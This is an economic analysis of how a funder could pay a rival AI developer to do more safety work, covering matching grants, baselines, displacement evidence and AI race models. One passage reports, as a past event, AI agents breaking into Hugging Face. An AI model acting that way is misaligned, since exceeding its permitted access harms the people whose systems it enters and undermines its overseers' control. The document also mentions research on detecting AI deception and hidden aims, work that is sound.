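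With either kind of matching, the funder has to use money that it would not otherwise have spent on the same safety work. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* illustrates this with a government that uses a fixed amount of tax to provide a public good and subsidise private contributions to it. If the subsidy is 50 cents in the dollar, a household that contributes a dollar pays only 50 cents, but the government has 50 cents less to spend on the good itself. The total rises by only the 50 cents the household paid, so adding to the total is no cheaper with the subsidy, and the household has no reason to give more. A developer could make this mistake by taking its match from a fixed fund for public safety tests that the recipient would also have used.

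### Matching at the spillover share

To reach the efficient level of 100, the matching rate *m* would have to be 80%, because the recipient's rule gives 20/(1 − *m*) = 100. This is also the share of the benefit that goes to everyone other than the recipient (30% to the funder and 50% to third parties).

A standard rule for grants between governments is to base the matching rate on the share of the benefit that goes to outsiders. Oates recommended matching grants for local activities whose benefits cross borders, such as basic research, and unconditional grants for other purposes, such as helping poorer areas. *The Optimal Taxation Approach to Intergovernmental Grants* (Dahlby 2009) states the rule exactly, setting the matching rate equal to the share of the total marginal benefit that goes to non-residents.

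The rule works because the recipient pays the same share of the costs as it gets of the benefits. A recipient that gets 20% of the benefit and pays 20% of the cost will stop spending at the same point as one that gets all the benefit and pays all the cost.

The rule suits a funder that counts everybody's gains. A rival developer that followed it from the first dollar would pay $80 million for a benefit of $48 million (30 × ln(5)). Even if it matched only spending above the baseline, it would pay $64 million. A government that counts only its own residents would have a similar problem, but a milder one if many of the third parties live in the country.

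The rule gives a low matching rate when the spillover is small. According to *Earmarked Grants and Accountability in Government*, economists generally think that matching does harm when there are no significant spillovers. So a funder shouldn't match the recipient's work on faults that annoy only the recipient's own customers.

Dahlby also adjusts the rule for the cost of raising money. An extra dollar of tax costs society more than a dollar, because people change their behavior to pay less tax. The matching rate should be higher if the granting government can raise money more cheaply than the recipient government, and lower in the opposite case.

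A government that funds a well-financed AI company is probably in the second position. Suppose it counts everybody's benefits, but each dollar of tax costs society $1.25. The recipient always pays 20 under matching, so the government pays for every extra dollar of spending. It should stop raising spending where 100/*s* = 1.25, which gives spending of 80 and a matching rate of 75% instead of 80%.

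### Payment for a stated level

The funder can also promise a lump sum if the recipient's safety spending reaches a stated level, and nothing if it falls short. Together the two companies gain most where the next dollar is worth a dollar to the pair:

20/*s* + 30/*s* = 1, which gives *s* = 50.

Raising safety spending from $20 million to $50 million costs the recipient $30 million and brings it 20 × ln(50/20) = $18.3 million in benefit, so it needs at least $11.7 million to agree. The increase is worth $27.5 million to the funder, which will pay up to that amount. Any payment in between makes both better off. The payment only transfers money between them, so they have no reason to choose a level other than $50 million, where their combined net gain is largest.

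This avoids the problem with matching, because the funder doesn't have to pay more for the earlier dollars to get the later ones. A carefully designed match could also avoid it if the funder paid a different rate on each dollar between $20 million and $50 million, always just enough to make that dollar worthwhile for the recipient. The rate would climb from zero to 60%, and the funder would pay $11.7 million in total.

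The payment determines how the two companies divide the joint gain of $15.8 million (27.5 − 11.7). A funder that can make a final offer will pay just over $11.7 million and keep nearly all of the gain, while a recipient in that position will ask for almost $27.5 million. If they split the gain equally, the funder pays $19.6 million and each company gains $7.9 million.

The outcome also depends on what each side could do if the talks failed. If the funder could gain $5 million from a similar deal with another developer, it wouldn't pay this recipient more than $22.5 million. The recipient might threaten to stop safety work altogether unless the funder pays. The funder shouldn't believe this, because the recipient would hurt itself by spending less than $20 million.

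The results for all four kinds of payment follow, in millions of dollars. Gains are measured from the baseline and are net of each company's costs.

| Terms | Safety spending | Funder pays | Funder's gain | Recipient's gain | Pair's joint gain | Third parties' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional grant of 10 | 20 | 10 | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching from the first dollar | 30 | 10 | 2.2 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 20.3 |
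| Matching above the baseline | 40 | 10 | 10.8 | 3.9 | 14.7 | 34.7 |
| Stated level, gain split equally | 50 | 19.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 45.8 |

The funder does better from matching above the baseline than from an equal split at the stated level, although the two developers together do worse. A funder that can set the matching rate but would have to negotiate a lump sum may therefore choose matching. The lump sum is better for the funder only if it is below $16.7 million.

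Payment for a stated level also gives the recipient nothing if it falls short. A recipient that realises in the autumn that it will reach only 45 instead of the required 50 may as well cut back, whereas under matching it would still get something for every extra dollar it spent. The funder also needs a way to check that the recipient spent the 50 on safety.

### What the terms can and cannot do

The two companies get 65% of their possible joint gain if the funder matches spending from the first dollar, 93% if it matches only spending above the baseline, and all of it if it pays for a stated level of safety work.

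But even perfect terms can't raise safety work above 50, because the deal leaves out third parties, who get half of the benefit. To get past 50, the funder needs to capture a larger share of the benefit or have someone else contribute money.

The same derivations work for other shares. Let *r* be the recipient's share of the benefit and *f* the funder's. The table gives the formulas and their results for three funders when *r* is 20%.

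| Terms | Safety spending | *f* = 10% | *f* = 30% | *f* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional grant | 100*r* | 20 | 20 | 60 (funder pays for everything) |
| Matching from the first dollar | 100 × the larger of *r* and *f* | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Matching above the baseline | 50 × (*f* + √(*f*² + 4*r*²)) | 26 | 40 | 66 |
| Stated level | 100(*r* + *f*) | 30 | 50 | 80 |

The formula for an unconditional grant holds only while *f* is less than about 2.7 times *r*, so the last funder is an exception.

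A funder with a 60% share of the benefit can raise safety spending to 60 with plain matching, but a funder with a 30% share can't raise it above 50 even with the best contract. A well-designed contract is therefore a poor substitute for a large stake in the result. A funder with a 10% share would lose money by matching from the first dollar, because it would lose more on spending that was going to happen anyway than it would gain from the extra spending.

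In the main example, raising spending from 20 to 50 creates about $62 million of value net of cost, while raising it from 20 to the efficient level of 100 creates $81 million. Half of the efficient spending achieves more than half of the gain because the first dollars above the baseline do the most good.

### Other benefit curves

These numbers depend heavily on the shape of the benefit curve. With a logarithmic curve, a pair that gets half of the benefit spends half of the efficient amount, but this isn't true of curves in general.

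Suppose instead that safety work is worth 20 × √*s* in total. The next dollar adds 10/√*s* to that total, so the efficient level is again 100. A pair with half of the benefit stops where 5/√*s* = 1, at a budget of 25, a quarter of the efficient level. With this curve, the fraction of efficient spending that a pair reaches is the square of its share of the benefit.

On its own, the recipient would spend only 4. An unconditional grant would leave spending at 4, matching from the first dollar would raise it to 16, and matching above the baseline would raise it to about 18. The four methods rank in the same order as before, but knowing the baseline is hardly worth the effort, because the funder wastes little by matching a baseline of 4.

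If returns diminish faster than they do under a logarithmic benefit, the pair gets closer to the efficient level. For example, if the next dollar is worth 10,000/*s*² to everyone combined, the efficient level is still 100, but the pair reaches 71.

Nobody knows which curve is right for AI safety, and it probably varies between projects. Routine testing of a single product may run out of easy discoveries quickly, in which case two companies could get fairly close to the efficient level by themselves. Open-ended research on detecting deception may keep producing useful results as budgets grow, so a deal between two companies would leave most of the worthwhile work undone. Unfortunately, this kind of research also benefits third parties most.

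### When only one side can commit

Payment for a stated level works only if the recipient believes the funder will pay. Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006), in *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods*, asked what happens when one contributor, Rome, can make a binding promise and the other, Greece, cannot.

To illustrate the formulas, we can assume each country has $60 million and the same preferences as the two developers that paid for shared tests. With no promises, each country gives $20 million, for a total of $40 million.

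Rome could commit to a fixed contribution, whatever Greece does. It would then promise to give nothing, and Greece, knowing this, would give 30. The total would fall from 40 to 30 because Rome's commitment lets it free-ride on Greece.

If Rome commits to a matching rate instead, it adds 50 cents to every dollar from Greece. Greece gives 30 and Rome 15, for a total of 45. Greece is worse off than if nobody had promised anything, because it pays 10 more and the total rises by only 5.

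Rome can also promise a stated sum on the condition that Greece gives at least a stated amount. The total then reaches 60, which is the efficient level for the two countries. This is Boadway and colleagues' most striking result, since one believable promise is enough. (If both countries could commit to matching each other, they would also get to 60.)

Greece and Rome pay 60 in total in all three cases below, but how they split it depends on what would happen if Greece fell short. Greece pays 45 if Rome can credibly threaten to give nothing, about 33 if neither can commit after a breakdown, and only 30 if Greece can credibly refuse to give any more.

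With these numbers, though, Rome does better from matching than from the efficient arrangement unless it can threaten to give nothing. The funder in the main example is similarly tempted to choose matching when it would have to share the gain from a lump-sum deal.

Rome and Greece are the only beneficiaries in the model, so "efficient" there means best for the two of them. AI safety work also benefits third parties, who get half of the benefit in the main example. In that example, the same kind of promise brings spending to 50, the best level for the pair, but the efficient level is 100.

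The funder may not be able to commit. Boadway and colleagues mention unkept promises of international aid and leave open what determines which countries can bind themselves. Two companies are in a better position than countries because they can sign a contract and go to court over it. A government may find it harder to bind its successors.

Boadway and colleagues found that Rome gains nothing by offering matching or a conditional sum for the first good alone if both countries later contribute to a second public good. The neutrality theorem applies to the second good, so a country that has paid more toward the first gives less to the second, and the other country makes up the difference.

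Two developers could have this problem if, after agreeing on evaluators at the recipient, they both paid into a joint safety body. The recipient could spend more on evaluators as agreed, then put less into the joint body and leave the funder to make up the shortfall. In the model, Rome can restore efficiency with a single conditional promise covering both goods, provided the countries contribute to both at the same time. The developers would likewise do well to settle both contributions in one contract.

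## Finding out what the recipient would have done without the money

Matching above the baseline doubled safety spending in the main example, from $20 million to $40 million, but only because the funder knew that the recipient would have spent $20 million anyway. A real funder would have to learn that figure from the recipient, which has good reason to understate it.

The recipient knows which evaluators it plans to hire and which tests its lawyers insist on. The funder can ask to see a budget, but budgets change during the year, and only a few managers may know some of the plan. The lower the contract sets the baseline for what the recipient would have spent anyway, the more of the recipient's ordinary spending the funder pays for.

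### What a wrong baseline costs

Suppose the contract sets the baseline at $10 million because the recipient can show that it spent that much last year. The recipient plans to spend $20 million even without the funder's money, but doesn't disclose this. The funder suspects the plan and chooses its matching rate accordingly, but can't prove it.

An extra dollar of safety work costs the recipient the same as before, so at a matching rate of *m* it still spends *s* = 20/(1 − *m*). But the funder now pays *m*(*s* − 10), which comes to

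(1 − 20/*s*)(*s* − 10) = *s* − 30 + 200/*s*.

The funder's net gain is now largest where

30/*s* − 1 + 200/*s*² = 0, or *s*² − 30*s* − 200 = 0, which gives *s* = 35.6.

The funder pays about $11.2 million instead of $10 million and gets $4.4 million less safety work. It lowers its matching rate from 50% to 44%, because a higher rate would also apply to $10 million that the recipient would have spent anyway. The funder's net gain falls from $10.8 million to $6.1 million, while the recipient's rises from $3.9 million to $7.2 million. Third parties lose almost $6 million.

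A funder that really believed the false figure would do even worse. Thinking that the recipient gains very little from safety work and needs a lot of encouragement, it would offer to match at about 70%. The recipient would then spend $66 million, and the funder would pay $39 million for a benefit of $36 million. Third parties would gain, since $66 million is closer to the efficient level of $100 million, but a funder would be unlikely to repeat the mistake.

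If the funder sets the baseline too high, the recipient may reject the offer. For example, if the funder offers to pay 50% of everything above $30 million, a recipient spending $20 million would have to spend $15 million more of its own money to reach $40 million. It would gain only $13.9 million in benefit, so it turns the offer down and keeps spending $20 million.

The recipient may also hold back spending to qualify for more money later. Suppose it knows that the funder will use this year's spending as the baseline. If it cuts its budget from $20 million to $10 million for a year, it saves $10 million but loses $13.9 million in benefit, for a net loss of $3.9 million. The lower baseline then earns it $3.3 million a year, so the cut pays off if the funding lasts two years but not if it lasts one. Everyone together loses $59 million in the year of the cut.

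If the funder pays a lump sum for a stated level of spending, the contract doesn't need to specify a baseline. But the recipient can still claim a low baseline when the two sides bargain over the price.

### What developers would pay for anyway

A funder that can't trust the recipient's figures can try to work out which safety work makes money for the recipient. In Tsoy's model, the provider of a language model doesn't pay for accidents, but its business customers do, so they will pay higher fees for a safer language model. The provider decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each customer over the fee. The customers then add their own safety training before competing with one another.

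In this model, the provider generally spends more on safety when accidents cost its customers more, when the market is larger, when it has more bargaining power and when more firms use its AI. It spends less when safety training is expensive. A funder should therefore expect a developer that sells to many banks and hospitals to spend a lot on safety even without a grant, at least on the kind of safety those customers notice.

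In the model, funding the provider's safety training can also displace training by its customers. Each customer wants a certain amount of safety training and adds whatever the provider hasn't supplied. If the provider does more, its customers do less by the same amount, so the total stays the same until the provider alone supplies more than they want. A funder could therefore pay for training that the provider wouldn't otherwise have done, and the products people use might be no safer. A subsidy to customers raises the total while they are still adding their own training, and a subsidy to the provider can raise it once they have stopped.

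Tsoy's paper covers errors such as toxic replies and bad legal advice, but not catastrophic risks. Its main model has only one provider, so there is no race between developers, and the customers are all alike. The paper is a better guide to the baseline for everyday safety work than for the work that matters most to a funder worried about disasters.

A more general argument against this kind of funding is that a company will do profitable safety work anyway, so outside money for that work mostly displaces the company's own. The same is true of outside research that the company would have done itself a few months later.

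What a recipient would have done without the money can also change. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, developers had more reason to fear lawsuits and new laws, so they probably became willing to pay for work they would previously have skipped. It is speculative to conclude that preventing small, visible accidents is useless or even harmful because accidents frighten companies and governments into spending more. Letting accidents happen for that reason would gamble with other people's safety.

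The best reply to the general argument is that some safety work has no commercial motive. A company will win few customers by studying whether a far more capable future model could hide its aims, and the threat of damages gives it no reason to prevent human extinction, since no court would be left to award them. Some managers will fund this work because they care about it, so some would happen without a grant, but companies won't do much of it for profit. A grant for a published method of detecting deception, like the one among the five invented projects, would therefore displace much less of the recipient's own spending than a grant for tests that prevent expensive recalls.

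The dividing line can move, though. Once customers let agents work unsupervised for days, an agent that deceives them is bad for business, so research on deception starts to pay for itself.

### Whether the money sticks

The reasoning behind the neutrality theorem implies that a recipient that already pays for safety should treat an unconditional grant like any other income. Yet many studies of governments have found that grants mostly add to spending on their intended purpose. Economists call this the flypaper effect, because the money sticks where it hits. If the effect held generally, a funder could simply give money to the recipient's safety team.

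Knight (2002), in *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-out of State Government Spending*, argued that federal grants raise state spending much less than they appear to. A state whose voters want roads will spend its own money on them and also press Congress for grants, so grants and spending rise together even if neither causes the other. For example, Massachusetts wanted to move a decaying Boston highway underground, and the Speaker of the House, who came from the state, secured federal money for it.

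Knight's 2000 draft, *The Flypaper Effect Unstuck*, explains the method using 15 years of data on 47 states. In a simple comparison, an extra dollar of federal highway grants was associated with more than a dollar of extra highway spending. Knight then looked only at differences in grants that came from the political power of a state's members of Congress, such as their seniority and seats on transport committees. Such power should bring a state more money without making its voters want more highway spending. By this measure, an extra dollar of grants raised spending by only 12 cents.

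The estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error is 42 cents, so the data are consistent with anything from a 70-cent fall in spending to a 94-cent rise. But the estimate counts against the idea that spending rises by the full dollar.

*Federal-Aid Highways* (2004), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimates that displacement equalled about half of the increase in grants since 1982. It puts Knight's final estimate at roughly 90%. The estimates may differ partly because GAO counted road spending by local governments as well as states. GAO estimated that displacement rose from 18% in the early 1980s to almost 60% in the 1990s, though the true figure for the 1990s could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 97%.

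These highway grants were matching grants, which should have worked better than plain ones. The federal government usually paid up to 80% of a project's cost, up to a cap, but most states already spent far more than they needed to reach that cap, so spending another dollar of their own brought in no federal money. An AI funder could easily repeat this mistake. If it paid half of the recipient's budget from the first dollar, up to $10 million, the recipient would reach the limit at its usual budget of $20 million, and the grant would give it no reason to spend more. GAO found that matching programmes without a cap, such as Medicaid, generally led states to spend more of their own money.

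Health aid to poorer countries also seems to displace their governments' own health spending. Lu and colleagues concluded in 2010 that each extra dollar of aid between 1995 and 2006 reduced this spending by at least 43 cents, as reported in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2013). Researchers have disputed the data and methods behind such estimates. More recently, *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* also linked aid that passes through government budgets to lower health spending by those governments.

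The 2009 American stimulus is a counterexample. Congress gave states extra highway money and waived the usual requirement to contribute 20%, so displacement should have been easy. *Are State Governments Roadblocks to Federal Stimulus?* (Leduc and Wilson, 2015) compares states that received more with states that received less. To avoid the problem Knight pointed out, it uses differences in grants predicted by a 1944 plan for a national highway network, which can't have reflected what voters wanted in 2009. Each dollar of grants raised highway spending by about 80 cents in 2010 and by $2 to $3 in total by 2012.

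States may have spent more than they received because federally funded roads needed other roadworks around them. Lobbying may also have mattered, since states whose politicians got a larger share of their donations from the public-works industry spent more of the money on highways. An AI developer might also spend more than it received if new evaluators found problems that its own engineers then had to fix, or if its safety team had enough influence to protect its budget.

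A grant's effect on the recipient's total spending can also fade over time. Leduc and Wilson describe a study by Gordon (2004), which found that federal money for schools in poor districts raised school spending dollar for dollar at first but by almost nothing in the long run. A funder that checks the recipient's budget after six months could greatly overestimate the grant's lasting effect.

In the main example, the first extra dollar of safety spending by the recipient is worth $1.50 to the funder. The next table applies that value to each estimate, as if AI developers behaved like these governments.

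| Evidence | Extra spending per dollar granted | Worth to the funder |
|---|---|---|
| US highways, 1983–1997 (Knight's draft) | $0.12 | $0.18 |
| US highways since 1982 (GAO) | about $0.50 | $0.75 |
| Health aid, 1995–2006 (Lu and colleagues) | at most $0.57 | at most $0.86 |
| US highways after the 2009 stimulus (Leduc and Wilson) | $2 to $3 | $3.00 to $4.50 |

A plain grant is worth making only if the figure in the last column is above a dollar, which means displacement must be below a third. Most of the evidence suggests that displacement is higher than that. A government that counted everybody's benefits would value the first extra dollar at $5, so its grant would be worth making if displacement were below 80%. It could therefore be much less careful in estimating the baseline than a rival developer.

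### Wind farms that needed no help

States and ministries answer to voters, so they may be a poor guide to how companies behave. The UN's Clean Development Mechanism offers evidence about companies. It let polluters in rich countries exceed their emission limits if they paid for equal cuts in developing countries, for example by buying carbon credits from a new wind farm. The credits were supposed to go only to projects that wouldn't have gone ahead without them.

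Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, tested this with data on 1,346 wind farms in India, 476 of which had registered for credits. They looked for subsidised farms that were plainly better investments than an unsubsidised farm built in the same state and year, meaning that they were larger, in a windier place and closer to the electricity grid.

For example, a subsidised 91.8-megawatt wind farm opened at Jangi in 2011. Another company completed a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away in the same year without a subsidy, even though the site had less useful wind and was 3 miles farther from a substation. If the small farm was worth building without help, the large one almost certainly was too.

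By this test, 257 of the 476 farms didn't need the money, and they received 52% of the credits. The real share is probably higher, because the method identifies only the obvious cases. Calel and colleagues calculate that handing out the subsidies by lottery would have wasted fewer of them.

The programme did worse than chance even though it checked every application. A developer had to show that its project would earn an adequate return only with the credits. But the developer supplied the figures, and officials often couldn't verify them. The Indian authorities also tended to favour large farms in good locations, which were the most likely to make money anyway. An AI funder that picks the most impressive proposals could have the same problem, because the recipient's managers will probably be impressed by them too.

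Each credit allowed a polluter elsewhere to emit another tonne, so the credits wasted on those 257 farms probably raised global emissions by 28 million tonnes. Similarly, total AI safety work would fall if a regulator let a developer do less of its own in return for funding work that a rival would have done anyway.

### Paying only the extra cost

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a Multilateral Fund that helps developing countries comply. The fund pays the "incremental cost", which is the cost of complying minus what the country or company would have spent otherwise.

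Suppose a refrigerator factory has to replace a worn-out production line. A line that uses the old chemical costs $3 million and one that uses a safe substitute costs $5 million (these numbers are invented), so the incremental cost is $2 million. The rule sensibly avoids paying for a line the factory needed anyway, but it still depends on a baseline. If the owner claims that the old line would have lasted another ten years, the incremental cost looks closer to $5 million. An owner who expects generous payments might even install the old technology first so that the fund would pay to replace it.

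Under the carbon-credit programme, some companies created pollution in order to be paid for removing it. Calel and colleagues recount that refrigerant factories in China and Russia ran overtime to make more of the by-product HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. The credits for destroying it were worth much more than the refrigerant.

An AI developer could similarly plan to test an agent for two weeks instead of twelve so that a funder would pay for the other ten. A funder can make this harder by including in the baseline everything that the law, the developer's customers or its published safety policy already requires. For example, a developer that has publicly promised twelve weeks of testing can't charge the funder for ten of them.

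Even an honest calculation of incremental cost can give too high a price, because it may leave out what the recipient gains. In the main example, the recipient would accept $11.7 million to raise its safety spending from $20 million to $50 million, but the incremental cost is $30 million. The increase is worth less than $30 million to the funder, so if it had to pay that much, it would refuse a deal that could have helped both companies.

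### Ways to set a baseline

The simplest baseline is past spending. American grant programmes often use a "maintenance of effort" rule, under which a state must keep spending what it spent in some earlier period to receive federal money. GAO recommends adjusting the figure for inflation. It also suggests matching only what the recipient spends above its earlier level, which would suit an AI funder well. The funder should base that level on years before anyone expected the funding, so that the recipient can't cut its budget to qualify.

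In an industry growing as fast as AI, past safety spending quickly becomes too low a baseline. The funder can partly correct for this by assuming that safety's share of the research budget stays constant. If the recipient spent $10 million of a $500 million research budget on safety last year, and that budget has since doubled, the baseline is $20 million. However, a growing company might not keep the share constant.

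Leduc and Wilson warn that maintenance-of-effort rules are hard to enforce, especially when states are short of money. The funder's only threat may be to withdraw its payment, which would reduce safety spending further.

A developer could instead announce its safety budget before it knows whether anyone will add to it. It would like the funder to see a small budget but customers and regulators to see a large one, so a public announcement should be more honest than a figure given privately to the funder. This works best for a company that cares a lot about looking careful. The announcement also has to come early, since a company already negotiating with a funder may decide that looking stingy for a few months is worth the extra funding.

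A funder can estimate what the recipient would have spent by looking at similar developers, without relying on the recipient's word. If three comparable companies spend 2% of their research budgets on safety, 2% is a reasonable first guess for the fourth. But there are few frontier developers, and they differ a lot. The guess will also be too high for an unusually careless company, the kind a funder might most want to help. As in the example with a baseline of 30, that company could turn the offer down and carry on as before.

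The funder can also pay only for projects that the recipient has already turned down, which avoids having to estimate how much the recipient would have spent in total without the money. A list of proposals that managers rejected in the last budget round is good evidence of what the company wouldn't do by itself. But once managers know about the scheme, they can reject good projects in the hope that the funder will pay for them.

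Suppose a project costs $10 million and is worth $12 million to the recipient. The recipient gains $2 million if it pays for the project itself. If it rejects the project, it gains $12 million when the funder pays and nothing otherwise, so it will be tempted to reject the project if the chance of funding is above one in six. A funder could remove that temptation by funding fewer than a sixth of rejected projects, chosen at random, but this would leave many good projects undone. If the project were worth only $10.5 million to the recipient, the chance of funding would have to be below one in 21 to remove the temptation.

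Lotteries are more useful for measuring displacement. Suppose the funder receives 20 proposals of about the same quality, each costing $1 million, and picks ten at random to fund. A year later, all ten funded projects have gone ahead, and so have six of the ten unfunded ones. That suggests about six of the funded projects would have gone ahead anyway, so the funder has spent $10 million to get about four extra projects, or about $2.5 million each. With so few proposals, luck could easily change the result, so the funder would need to repeat the lottery over several rounds.

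If all the proposals come from one developer, the comparison can understate or overstate the grant's effect. The recipient might use the money it saved on the winners to pay for the losers. All 20 projects would go ahead, and the grant would seem to have achieved nothing when it had added eight. Or the recipient might shelve the losers and submit them again next year, which would make the grant look more useful than it was. Drawing lots between developers reduces both problems, but it requires more willing developers than the frontier of the industry is likely to have. A government that also funds smaller companies could run such a lottery among them and use the result as a rough guide to displacement at the larger ones.

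## Judging whether safety money also speeds up capability work

Displacement wastes the funder's money, and it can do harm if the recipient spends what it saves on making its models more capable. Even without displacement, the recipient may respond to having safer models by releasing them sooner or to more people. And if the money makes the recipient a stronger competitor, its rivals may take less care over safety to keep up. Any of these effects could outweigh the safety the funder is paying for.

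### Where the freed money goes

In the main example, an unconditional grant of $10 million leaves safety spending at $20 million and saves the recipient $10 million. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a developer racing at full speed puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and the rest into serving customers. If the recipient divided the saved money the same way, $5 million would go to capability research.

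Safety money might not speed up capability work, since a company that isn't short of money may just keep the cash. A start-up that is short of money is more likely to spend a grant on extra safety work, but it will probably spend some of it on capability research too.

### Safer models and more releases

Suppose the recipient releases 12 models or major updates a year, and each has a 4% chance of causing a serious accident (these numbers are invented). It can expect 12 × 4% = 0.48 accidents a year. The funder pays for better tests, which lower the chance to 3%. If the recipient still makes 12 releases, the expected number of accidents falls to 0.36. But if it feels safe enough to make 16, the expected number returns to 16 × 3% = 0.48. If releases rise by more than a third, the recipient can expect more accidents than before the funding.

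If the funded work cuts the risk per release by a fraction *c*, a rise in releases of *c*/(1 − *c*) cancels the reduction in total risk. For example, releases would have to double to cancel the benefit of tests that halve the risk per release, but an 11% rise would cancel the benefit of tests that cut it by a tenth.

Wider releases can also offset the safety improvement. If the recipient makes 15% more releases and each reaches 15% more people, the expected harm is 0.75 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 0.99 of what it was, assuming that an accident does more damage when more people use the model. Neither increase looks alarming by itself, but together they cancel almost all of the improvement.

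The funder should count only the extra releases its money caused, since a growing company would have released more models anyway. Extra releases have some value to customers, so a funder that cares about everybody shouldn't treat them as pure loss.

### When a safety improvement backfires

Risk compensation means taking more risks because each risky action has become safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), shows that this effect can more than cancel a safety improvement. The paper models two states, but rival companies face much the same choice.

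The two states race to deploy a dangerous technology, and each learns more about it over time. In every period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. A state gets 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and something in between if its rival wins safely. Stafford and colleagues call the size of this last loss enmity.

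In one example with enmity set at 0.3, the states can settle into a pattern where neither uses the most powerful version if each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is below about 17%, both use it at every stage.

Suppose safety research lowers the risk from 21% to 16%. Both states now switch to the powerful version. Working through the model with the example's other parameters, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Even a cut to 6% would leave the chance of disaster at about 6%, which is worse than before anybody did the research. (This assumes that the states would otherwise have settled on the safest pattern available to them.)

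The problem arises because fear was keeping the states from deploying the most powerful version they have. If both already deploy it, making it safer simply helps. High enmity makes them more likely to deploy it, because states that hate losing will take the risk anyway.

A funder should therefore find out whether the recipient is holding back a model because of the fault the funded work would fix. If it is, a small improvement could be worse than none, because it may be just enough to persuade the managers to release the model. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until those results would reduce the risk substantially. They also suggest working on the safety of a less powerful version, so that competitors have a reason to choose it.

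### Funding the leader or the laggard

A funder may also have to choose between recipients. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) found that helping the developer that is behind can make everyone less safe. That developer may still seem the natural choice, since it may be struggling to pay for safety at all.

In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, so a developer with twice its only rival's performance wins two times out of three. The odds that a developer avoids a disaster are

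*A* × (safety computing)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*.

A high *A* means that safety takes little computing power, and *α* determines how quickly safety improves as computing power increases. The most important number is *θ*, which measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Performance grows similarly with computing power, with exponent *β*.

Jensen and colleagues first assume that all developers are identical. In that case, cheaper computing power lowers safety exactly when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. For example, if *α* and *β* are both ½ and *θ* is 2, doubling a developer's computing power for both purposes multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by √2 ÷ 2, or about 0.71. Odds of 10 to 1 become about 7 to 1 because the extra danger outweighs the benefit of the extra safety work.

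They then let one developer get more performance from the same computing power than its competitor does. If *θ* is high, helping the laggard narrows the gap. The leader comes under more pressure and has less to spare for safety, while the laggard, still behind, uses much of the help to catch up. Helping the leader is better, because it then faces slightly less pressure and can spend more on safety. If *θ* is very high, helping neither is best.

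The advice reverses when *θ* is low and every developer can cause a disaster. Both developers are then willing to invest in safety, but a subsidy to the leader leaves the laggard so far behind that it cuts corners on safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the leader is better in almost all cases.

A very large subsidy to one developer can make the outcome almost perfectly safe, because no one else can compete and the winner can be careful without falling behind. This assumes that disasters harm developers and that they don't value reaching advanced AI sooner for its own sake. A funder that is also a competitor is unlikely to offer such a subsidy, because it would be helping a rival win the race.

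Funding the most cautious developer isn't always right. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, it is better to help the worried one. When their beliefs differ only somewhat, helping the worried one often lowers safety. If a disaster would hurt one developer less than the other, it is often better to help that one, because it may take terrible risks if it falls behind, whereas the more careful developer would still be fairly careful.

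The subsidy in the model is cheaper computing power, which the developer can use for anything. The results are therefore a warning against giving a recipient a discount on all its computing, and they apply much less to money that actually adds to safety work. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer for many combinations of assumed parameters but didn't prove them.

Stafford and colleagues give a reason to help some laggards. When enmity between rivals is high, a laggard with a decent chance of winning may gamble on a system it barely understands. If it catches up, it can match that system's performance with a safer design, so a close race can be less dangerous than an uneven one. But a laggard with no real chance usually gives up, and a little help may only tempt it back into the race.

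These models conflict partly because they involve different kinds of help. In one, the laggard gets cheaper computing power, and in the other it gains knowledge that makes its technology stronger and safer. So a funder that wants to help a laggard should probably pay for people and methods that help the laggard understand its own AI systems, and avoid general computing discounts.

### What the 2026 models imply about paying a competitor

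*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each has room to pursue both speed and safety.

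Above the critical number of firms, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to Dziuda, a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which competition pushes firms to deploy as fast as possible despite expected losses. General support for a competitor is therefore more defensible in an industry with three serious developers than in one with ten. However, Dziuda's model considers resources for all firms, so it is only a rough guide to funding one.

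Gan estimates how much of a safety improvement developers would cancel out by going faster. In the main scenario, three developers race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each puts half of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of a catastrophe along the way is 75%.

If safety research became 25% more productive and nobody changed speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But with less danger ahead, a month of delay prevents less harm, so the developers raise capability research to 61% of their computing power and the risk falls only to 66%. This cancels about a quarter of the gain. For larger improvements it cancels up to 34%, so better safety research still reduces the risk considerably.

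More productive safety research can also make developers slow down. When safety research is a quarter less productive than in the main scenario, the developers learn so little by waiting that they race at the maximum of 95%, with an 89% chance of catastrophe. Raising productivity to the main scenario's level slows them to 50%. Safety funding may therefore slow a race when safety research is going badly, but speed it up somewhat when it is going well.

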